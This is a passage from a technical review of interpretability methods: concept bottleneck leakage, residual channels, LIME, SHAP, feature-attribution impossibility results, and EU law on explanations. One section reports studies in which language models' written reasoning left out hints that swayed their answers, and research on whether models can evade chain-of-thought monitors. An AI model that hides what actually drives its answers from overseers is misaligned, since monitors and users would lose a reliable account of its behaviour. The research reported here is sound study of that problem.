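max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) ÷ √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) ÷ √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Spurs and joint narrowing often occur together, so their scores should be somewhat related. The subtraction removes this expected relationship and leaves only the excess. A model's overall result is the average over attributes for the first measure and over pairs of attributes for the second.

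These measures can detect problems that accuracy doesn't show. On computer-generated shapes, two models predicted every attribute and every outcome correctly. Parisini and colleagues then replaced the models' attribute scores with the true values. One model did as well as a combining rule trained on true values, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. Both leakage measures were higher for the second model.

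Concepts-task leakage correlated significantly with this loss of accuracy in all eight datasets, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was weakest for photographs of skin lesions, where it leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Interconcept leakage correlated significantly with the loss in five of the datasets.

The researchers also used the measures to test what causes leakage. Removing attributes increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum when the outcome depended on the attributes in a more complicated way increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values made some models fail to learn the task. The design that represents each attribute by a vector leaked information about the outcome at every setting the researchers tried. Its accuracy rose with the amount of this information in the vectors,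 regardless of how accurate the attributes were.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that the attributes carry the prediction. Concepts-task leakage is measured one attribute at a time, so it could miss information in the difference between two scores, as in the cat and dog example. It can also miss a model that bypasses its attributes. Skirzyński and colleagues measured four designs, and the one with almost no leakage (0.002, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others) was predicting from the image instead of from its attributes.

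*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler checks. The first shuffles the attribute labels before training, so that they no longer describe the pictures. A model that depends on what the attributes mean should then do no better than chance. On two collections of small pictures, a model with yes-or-no attribute values scored at or near chance, while the label-free method that uses CLIP was almost as accurate as before. The second check replaces a trained model's attribute values with the true ones. This raised the yes-or-no model's accuracy and sharply lowered the label-free model's.

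### Incomplete attribute sets

An attribute set C is incomplete if the input X contains further information about the outcome Y, which in symbols is I(Y;X|C) > 0. The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Havasi and colleagues turn this into a completeness score,

I(Y;C) ÷ I(Y;C,X)

which is 1 if the attributes contain everything relevant in the input and 0 if they are useless for predicting the outcome.

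Parisini and colleagues recommend a test before building a model. The developer trains rules that combine the true attribute values into a prediction, starting with a weighted sum and moving to more flexible rules. If only the flexible rules do well, the weighted sum is too simple. If none does well, the attributes are probably incomplete. On skin lesions, a rule using all 18 attributes distinguished benign from malignant 99.9% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a rule using 10 of them.

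The same test can make a set of attributes look more complete than it is. With all 112 bird attributes, the rule identified every species, but only because every bird of a species has the same labels and each species has a different list. Saralajew and colleagues found that labels for individual photographs identify far fewer birds.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is not suited to an attribute model if no further attributes are available. That would rule out many real tasks, which is the starting point of the main dispute about leakage.

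### Can leakage be harmless?

The usual view is that leakage makes the displayed explanation false, because the prediction rests partly on something other than the attributes shown. Havasi and colleagues note that a person supervising the model can't know whether a score is high because the attribute is present or because the score encodes something else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem is built into the method. Training requires each score to contain enough information to recover its attribute but allows it to contain more, and in the worst case a single score could encode the whole input.

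Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary. Labels are expensive, and developers can't foresee every attribute a task will need, so real attribute sets are usually incomplete. A model restricted to such a set will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. Espinosa Zarlenga, also first author of the paper on the vector design, therefore proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. Leakage counts as benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation.

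Suppose a knee model has attributes for spurs and narrowing but not for sclerosis, which also affects the grade. Its internal representation has parts that stand for the two attributes and a residual, R, that holds everything else. Sufficiency requires that

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The right side is everything the x-ray shows about the grade beyond spurs and narrowing, and the left side is how much of that the residual contains. The condition holds if the residual contains the signs of sclerosis and anything else the attributes leave out.

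Localisation requires that the information about each attribute sit in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects it. For attribute i, write C̄ᵢ for that part, Rᵢ for the residual that goes with it, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of the other attributes. The condition is

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

The right side is how much the attribute's true value adds when the other attributes are known. The left side is how much the correctable part adds when the rest of the representation is known. If the residual also contained the information about spurs, the left side would be close to zero, and correcting the spur score would barely change the grade.

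Espinosa Zarlenga encourages sufficiency by setting every attribute to its true value during training and penalising the errors that remain in the predicted outcome. The same penalty seems to encourage localisation, perhaps because reading the true value where it appears is simpler for a network than storing a second copy elsewhere.

In the main experiment, a model had 22 bird attributes and 500 unnamed numbers. With the penalty, it identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed numbers, and it detected the attributes about as well. Correcting its attributes also improved its predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' combining rules. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same with the penalty and 2.0 without it. Two independently trained models that differed only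 in their random starting values shared 4.5.

This is good evidence that a model with a large residual can still use its attributes, but weaker evidence that the attributes explain the predictions, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The model's accuracy on the birds was 26 percentage points higher than the independently trained model's, so the two must have named different species for at least a quarter of the photographs. Someone shown only the attributes would have had little chance of working out why they differed.

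Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage explains its predictions only partially if its attributes are incomplete. That seems to confuse the prediction with the outcome. Such a model can't fully account for how arthritic a knee is, but its attributes fully determine the grade it gives, even if the grade is wrong.

Extra information can be "benign" without being legitimate. If the hospital helps predict the grade in the training data, sufficiency requires the residual to capture the hospital as well as the sclerosis. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a concern but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions don't guarantee that correcting an attribute will improve the prediction.

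### Remedies and their costs

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the decimals that carry the hidden information. Rounding works best when the detector is trained independently, since a detector trained to improve the grade could still learn to report a spur whenever an x-ray comes from the specialist hospital. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that using both lowers accuracy because the detector and the combining rule can't adapt to each other.

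Relying on the attributes alone lowers accuracy only slightly when the set is complete. In Havasi and colleagues' test on birds, yes-or-no values gave 79.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best jointly trained model. Predicting the attributes in sequence recovered most of the difference, but its reported training time works out at about 4.6 hours, compared with 2.1 hours for plain yes-or-no values and under an hour for soft scores. When the set is incomplete, accuracy can fall sharply, as it did for the strict model with 22 bird attributes.

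Even yes-or-no values can carry a lot of information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues randomly split images of digits into two groups 100 times and used each split as a meaningless attribute. The resulting 100 yes-or-no values were enough to tell odd from even digits 78% of the time. Soft scores for the same attributes raised this to 92%.

Another option is to limit the information in each score. Almudévar and colleagues train the model to keep the score for a yes-or-no attribute close to 3 when the attribute is present and close to −3 when it is absent, and they add random noise to the score. X-rays with a spur would then score about 3 whichever hospital took them, and the noise would hide most of the remaining difference. Galliamov and colleagues' penalty is less selective because it also discourages information about the attribute itself. Neither method can supply a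 missing attribute, so a model with an incomplete set is likely to lose more accuracy as more leakage is removed.

A residual channel keeps the extra information but separates it from the attribute scores. Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the attributes and added unnamed yes-or-no variables to their model. With 100 of these variables for birds, or 20 for hospital records, it was about as accurate as a jointly trained model. But the channel's part of the prediction has no explanation, and a model trained only for accuracy may rely heavily on it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discourages this by switching the whole channel off at random during training, so that the model learns to use the attributes where it can.

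Removing the channel altogether can make a model perform worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is the sum of contributions from known attributes, contributions from unnamed ones, and a residual, which the developers kept. Without the residual, the known and unnamed attributes accounted for 100% of the state by construction, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

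### Reading an explanation when there is a residual channel

Suppose a model with a residual channel grades a knee as 3 and lists a bone spur and a narrowed joint. A doctor can check whether both findings are present, but she can't conclude that they are the reason for the grade. Changing one finding and recomputing the grade would show how much that finding matters when the channel stays the same. Marcou and colleagues point out that a correction often leaves the channel unchanged, so the model may keep using information that conflicts with the doctor's correction.

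It would help her more to see the grade with the channel switched off. Havasi and colleagues do this by replacing the unnamed variables with values estimated from the attributes alone. If the grade is still 3, the attribute scores are enough to produce it, although they may contain leakage. If it drops to 1, something unnamed in the x-ray made the difference. That could be sclerosis or a sign of which hospital took the x-ray, and she can't tell which from the explanation.

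*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) applies the same comparison to a whole system. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is the same with and without the channel. Debot and Marra found that existing designs relied heavily on the channel when trained only for accuracy, and that penalizing disagreement between the two predictions reduced this reliance.

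The score can be low even when no attributes are missing. Debot and Marra give the example of an outcome that is positive when exactly one of two attributes is present. The two attributes determine the outcome, but no weighted sum of them can represent that rule, so a model that uses a weighted sum has to get the answer through the channel. A model with a more flexible combining rule would rely less on the channel but be harder for a person to follow.

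## How does this compare with explaining a black box afterwards?

Most post-hoc explanations of a black box score its input features, such as pixels, words or the entries on a loan application. A feature's score is meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction, but there are several ways to define a contribution.

### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmaps colour each pixel by its gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The gradient can be close to zero for a pixel that matters a lot. For example, if a network already gives "dog" a probability near 100%, slightly darkening one spot will barely change the output. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by starting from a reference image, often all black, and blending it gradually into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the result by how much the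 pixel changed. With a black reference, a pixel that is black in the real image scores zero, even if its darkness matters.

Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the small grids in the last layers of an image network, each of which shows where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. In networks that suit CAM, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the grids' averages. CAM adds up the grids themselves with the same weights, so the average of the resulting map equals the class score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks by using averaged gradients as the weights.

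### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates the black box around a single input. To explain why a classifier labelled an email fraudulent, LIME

1. makes many copies of the email with random words deleted
2. runs each copy through the classifier and records the output
3. gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original
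4. fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which words are present, using only a few words.

The last step chooses the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies, f is the classifier and π(z) is the closeness of a copy to the original. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. For pictures, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

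LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. But the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes the explanations uncertain. The choice of pieces also matters. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch is responsible for the tone of the whole picture, so a list of patches can't explain the label. However, LIME can measure how well its weighted sum fits the copies, so the user can see when the fit is poor.

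### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

In an invented example, a filter scores emails for fraud from 0 to 100 using two features, the word "urgent" and a link.

| Email contains | Score |
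|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| "Urgent" only | 30 |
| Link only | 20 |
| Both | 80 |

For an email with both "urgent" and a link, adding "urgent" first raises the score by 20, and adding the link then raises it by 50. In the opposite order, the link adds 10 and "urgent" adds 60. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives "urgent" (20 + 60) ÷ 2 = 40 points and the link (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30 points. These add up to 70, the whole difference between 10 and 80.

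With M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other features and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, there are more than half a million sets to consider for each one, so practical versions use a sample. Most models also can't run with a feature missing. SHAP therefore fills the gap with values from other examples and averages the outputs.

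Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up feature contributions, only the one based on Shapley values meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

### Looking for attributes inside a trained network

A radiologist can't tell from scores for pixels and words whether the network detected a bone spur. Researchers try to find out with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from the numbers inside a trained network. If the probe succeeds, the network's internal state contains information about the attribute.

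Koh and colleagues trained probes on the standard networks from their x-ray and bird experiments and compared them with their attribute models.

| Measure | Probe on standard network | Attribute model |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| X-rays: correlation with recorded values | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Birds: share of attribute values wrong | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Birds: F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

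The attribute models had an advantage because the whole detector learned from the attribute labels, while the probes could only take weighted sums of numbers that the standard network had learned for another purpose. A probe's failure can also be informative, since a probe for sclerosis ought to do badly if the network grades knees without representing sclerosis.

Koh and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe doesn't show that the attribute affects the prediction. A network could represent joint narrowing without using it. Testing this would require changing only the network's internal representation of narrowing, and a probe doesn't show how to do that. An attribute model lets a user change the attribute directly, although leakage can distort the result.

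Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, go a step further and divide a finished network's prediction among named attributes. The last layer of an image network typically computes the score for a class as w·a plus a constant, where a is a list of numbers describing the picture and w is the list of weights for the class. The method trains a detector for each of 660 objects and parts, such as "hedge" and "sofa". Each detector is also a list of weights, q, so the class weights can be rewritten as

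w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

where the multipliers s are positive and r is whatever remains. The method adds attributes one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder. Multiplying every term by a then splits the score for a particular picture into one contribution per attribute, plus a contribution from the remainder.

For a picture that a network classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21% of the score. Six other attributes, including "palm", "sculpture" and "sheep", contributed between 3% and 8% each, and the remaining 46% didn't correspond to any named attribute. The explanation doesn't change the network, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. But the 21% may not be specific to hedges, because the "hedge" detector might respond to any dense foliage. The unnamed 46% is also left unexplained, much like the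 part of a prediction that comes through a large residual channel in an attribute model.

### Can anyone check the explanation?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that if a simple explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation simple enough to be useful must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, so users can't trust either the explanation or the model.

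The 90% figure is less damaging than it sounds, because a user can run both models on the case at hand and see whether they agree. Rudin's more serious objection is that two models can agree for different reasons, so an approximation can match every output and still use a feature that the original never receives. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

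Heatmaps are weak in a different way because they leave out too much. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog has almost identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct class, so a reader may take it as evidence that the network recognised the dog.

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read in the first place. When the data already consist of meaningful entries, such a model often loses little accuracy. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. The argument is weaker for photographs, where attribute models can still lose several percentage points of accuracy.

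*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that post-hoc explanations are hard to check because of how models are trained. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so a network need not compute them from quantities that a person could name. A post-hoc method may still find a correct explanation, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds that the faithfulness of feature scores varies with the task and the model, so a method that passes a test on one system may fail on another.

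A model's developer can also make its explanations misleading on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a company could deploy a model that decides purely by race while both methods attribute its decisions to harmless features.

### When explanations disagree

People who have no way to check one explanation often compare several. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree.

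The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news by topic, they took the 11 words each method ranked as most important. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked individual pixels with a correlation of only 0.001.

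Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary reason, such as a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the fraud filter, deleting "urgent" from the email lowers the score by 60 points, while SHAP gives the word 40, and both figures are correct. The practitioners struggled because they didn't know which question they needed answered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method makes assumptions, and that developers should report them alongside every heatmap or ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the black box so that different methods agree more closely on it. That makes the explanations less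 confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains the same model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider strongly correlated features, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. Depending on the random numbers used in training, a credit model may rely mainly on one or the other, with the same accuracy. They give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning free of ties, all at once. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% showed this instability. They propose averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable.

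This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn which features matter in general, but less so for explaining a particular decision, since each ranking can be accurate for its own model. Attribute models can also have this problem. For example, bone spurs and joint narrowing tend to occur together, so two training runs could weight them differently.

### What feature scores cannot show

Suppose the fraud filter blocks every email that scores above 35, and a customer whose email was blocked wants to know whether deleting "urgent" would get it through. With the filter in the table, it would, because the score would fall to 20. But another filter might start at 10 and simply add 40 for "urgent" and 30 for a link. It would also score the email 80, and SHAP would again give "urgent" 40 points and the link 30. Deleting "urgent" would leave a score of 40, so this filter would still block the email.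 Because the SHAP values are the same for both filters, the customer can't tell from them whether deleting "urgent" would work.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the feature scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a set of reference examples.
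- Linearity: if a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near a given input, the researchers construct one model that responds each way, and the two models receive identical scores. A user might want to know, for instance, whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Any test based on the scores then satisfies, in the worst case,

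sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out. A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when increasing it would lower the model's score. Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone, the average score is 50, and one applicant scores 70. The SHAP value for that applicant's income is +20, but a slightly higher income would lower the score to 65. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, even for a family of simple curves, the SHAP value has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

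The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to bend sharply away from the input, as neural networks can, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum. It also doesn't apply to very small changes, for which the plain gradient gives the right answer. The theorem describes the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to guessing in experiments with trained networks, both on which direction of change would raise the output and on whether a feature mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did better than guessing on images. The image test scored single pixels, which few users would ask about, so it is weak evidence about larger patches.

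*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that it is unsurprising for simple scores to fail on complicated models. It proves instead that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for scoring groups of features, which suggests that part of the problem is dividing the input too finely.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what you want to know, then changing the input and running the model again. This is easy with a loan application, but nobody can readily produce an x-ray of the same knee without its bone spur. An attribute model allows a similar test because the user can change the spur score, although the test shows how the prediction depends on the score and not on the spur itself.

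By Merry and colleagues' standard, feature scores are not explanations, because they are not testable claims about the model. An example of such a claim is "This part of the model produces a risk curve that is lowest at age 50." Feature scores can serve as evidence for a claim like this, as they do in some of the most convincing uses of post-hoc methods.

### What post-hoc methods find

The main advantage of post-hoc methods is that they work on models that already exist, including the most accurate ones. They also don't need a list of attributes, so they can reveal a clue that nobody thought to list.

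Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. An attribute list for telling wolves from huskies would probably cover ears, eyes and fur, but not snow. If a model were restricted to that list, any reliance on snow could show up only indirectly, through errors or leakage.

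LIME revealed a similar flaw in a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers, and it was right only 57% of the time on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 89% on the original posts and 69% on the web pages. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the original posts would have chosen the worse model.

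Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used explanations to diagnose a model and then repair it. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model from Google, on posts from the social network Gab. Their method scores a word by masking it, varying the words around it, and measuring the average change in the output. Words such as "muslim" scored highly whatever the context. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the scores of 25 group names, so that it had to rely more on the surrounding words. They tested it on new Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names but, they assumed, no hate speech.

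| Version | Harmless articles classified correctly | F1 on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 0.679 |
| Group names deleted | 89.8% | 0.634 |
| Mild penalty | 83.2% | 0.695 |
| Strong penalty | 90.1% | 0.667 |

The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the names did, with a smaller loss on real hate speech. The result doesn't depend on the word scores being perfectly faithful, because they were used to form a hypothesis that was then tested independently on news articles. This is a much safer use of a post-hoc explanation than presenting it to a user as the reason for a single decision.

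### Making explanations of the input verifiable

One way to check a heatmap is to erase everything it marks as unimportant and see whether the prediction stays the same. But erasing part of a picture creates an unnatural one. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour might change the network's prediction even if the sky played no part in the original one, because the network has never processed such a picture.

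They solve this by changing the network. They define an explanation as the smallest part of the picture that keeps the output within a small margin ε of the original when other content replaces the rest. Their method alternates between finding that part for each training picture and adjusting the network so that erasing the rest has little effect and its outputs stay close to the original network's. In tests where they knew which parts of the picture mattered, the explanations matched those parts.

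These explanations are much easier to check than an ordinary heatmap because anyone can repeat the erasure test on a new picture. However, they describe the adjusted network, so a hospital relying on them would have to use that network instead of the original. They show which region was sufficient but, like heatmaps, don't show what in it mattered.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences and mention any attribute, without a list prepared in advance. Reasons written after the answer can't have influenced it. If the model writes its reasoning first, that text can affect the answer, but so can other parts of the computation.

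In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer with no sign that the hint had influenced it.

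A model's description of its own method can be wrong even when there is no reason for deception. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

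Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. Models seldom need written reasoning to moderate a short comment, so the reasons they state for a verdict deserve less trust. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for current models.

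A justification written after the verdict may cite reasons that had no effect on it. Splitting the verdict into questions avoids part of this problem if a fixed rule combines the answers, because the verdict then depends on answers such as "targets a protected group: yes". Neither method shows how the model arrived at each answer.

Researchers are also building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, without relying on the model's own account. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is proving feasible, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A translation is also a post-hoc explanation, so someone still has to test whether it matches what the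 model computed.

### What European law asks of an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

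The court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

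The ruling doesn't require any particular kind of model. A credit agency with a black box could rerun it with a higher income for the applicant and report that an extra €300 a month would have changed the outcome. A list of SHAP values would be a weaker answer, since it can't reliably show what a change in the data would do. The word "actually" also counts against a justification that only sounds plausible, including one written by a language model and never checked against the computation.

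An attribute model has a clearer advantage when the input is a photograph or a text, because telling someone which pixels would have changed the result explains nothing. A person can understand and dispute the statement that the system would have decided differently if it had not found a bone spur. But if the spur score also carries leaked information, such as which hospital took the x-ray, the statement leaves out part of the procedure the system applied, and an attribute model could fail the court's test for the same reason as a heatmap.

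## How are attributes used to catch and correct errors?

Reporting attributes along with a prediction gives more ways to catch and correct mistakes. The system can withhold a prediction that conflicts with its attributes, a developer can measure how often each attribute is wrong, and a user can correct an attribute and recompute the result.

### Rejecting predictions that don't fit their attributes

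A German 80 km/h speed limit sign is round, has a red border and shows the digits 8 and 0. If a network classifies a sign as an 80 km/h limit but the attribute detectors find no 8, either the network or a detector has made a mistake.

Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, turned this idea into a rule. They used photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign, with attributes for colour, shape, digits and symbols. For each type, they listed the attributes that a sign must have and any that identify it on their own, as a bicycle symbol identifies a bicycle lane. A program uses the detected attributes to find the set Ŷ of sign types that fit them. It accepts the network's prediction ŷ only if

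Ŷ = {ŷ}

which means that the attributes fit the predicted type and no other. If they fit no type, several types or a different type, the program rejects the prediction.

The researchers tested five versions of the network, which differ in whether the sign type and the attributes influence each other. In the table, "errors caught" is the share of wrong predictions that the program rejected, calculated from the other columns.

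| How the network predicts | Accuracy before rejection | Share rejected | Accuracy of accepted predictions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign type and attributes separately | 92.3% | 15.1% | 98.1% | 79% |
| Attributes using the predicted sign type (two versions) | 90.8–92.0% | 10.2–12.6% | 95.3% | 47–56% |
| Sign type using the predicted attributes (two versions) | 97.9–98.0% | 10.2–11.7% | 99.3–99.4% | 69–71% |

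The check caught the largest share of errors when the network predicted the attributes without using the sign type. Detectors that receive the predicted type probably tend to report attributes that fit it, even when that type is wrong.

Rejection also creates unnecessary work, because most of the rejected predictions were right. Out of 1,000 signs, the most accurate version would reject about 117, of which only about 14 would be errors. A person or another system would still have to deal with the other 103.

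Checking a prediction against its attributes suits traffic signs because regulations specify what each sign looks like. Knee x-rays have no equivalent specification, so a hospital could reject only clear contradictions, such as a grade of 0 with a large bone spur. The check also requires a prediction that doesn't come from the attributes alone. A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from the attribute scores, so the two will almost always agree, even when the scores are wrong.

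### Auditing each attribute

To find out how often a detector is wrong, a developer can have people label a random sample of inputs and compare their answers with the detector's. Suppose a radiologist checks 200 x-rays for bone spurs and disagrees with the detector on 10. The estimated error rate is 5%, but another sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard formula for the range of plausible error rates, the Wilson interval, is

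(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed error rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. If the radiologist checked 800 x-rays and found 40 errors, it would narrow to between 3.7% and 6.7%. Halving the width of the interval therefore takes about four times as many labels.

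Rare attributes need larger samples. If only 20 of the 200 x-rays show a spur and the detector misses 2 of them, it misses an estimated 10% of spurs, but the confidence interval runs from 3% to 30%. The developer could narrow the interval by adding x-rays on which a radiologist has found a spur and using them only to estimate the share of spurs the detector misses.

The sample should also come from the place where the system will be used. Koh and colleagues warn that a detector can rely on a misleading pattern and still score well if the test data contain the same pattern. An audit at one hospital therefore doesn't establish the error rate at another with different x-ray machines.

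Each attribute needs its own audit because an average can hide poor answers about one attribute, such as the language model's answers about knees in the robot experiment. When Skirzyński and colleagues exchanged those answers for the simulated expert's and changed nothing else, the benefits of the two sources' corrections also swapped.

Removing an attribute that the system detects badly can make a model less accurate once people correct its attributes. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the combining rule to ignore knees, which the detector recognised no better than chance. This made the model more accurate when it worked alone. But correcting every attribute then improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the original model, which ended up more accurate. If people will be checking the attributes, a developer may do better to keep one that they can see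 easily, even if the system detects it badly.

### Correcting an attribute and recomputing

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections to a model that grades knee x-rays. A program replaced the model's attribute scores with the recorded values, one attribute at a time, and recomputed the grade after each replacement. For every x-ray, it followed the same order, which the researchers had worked out from a separate set of examples. Correcting two of the ten attributes reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

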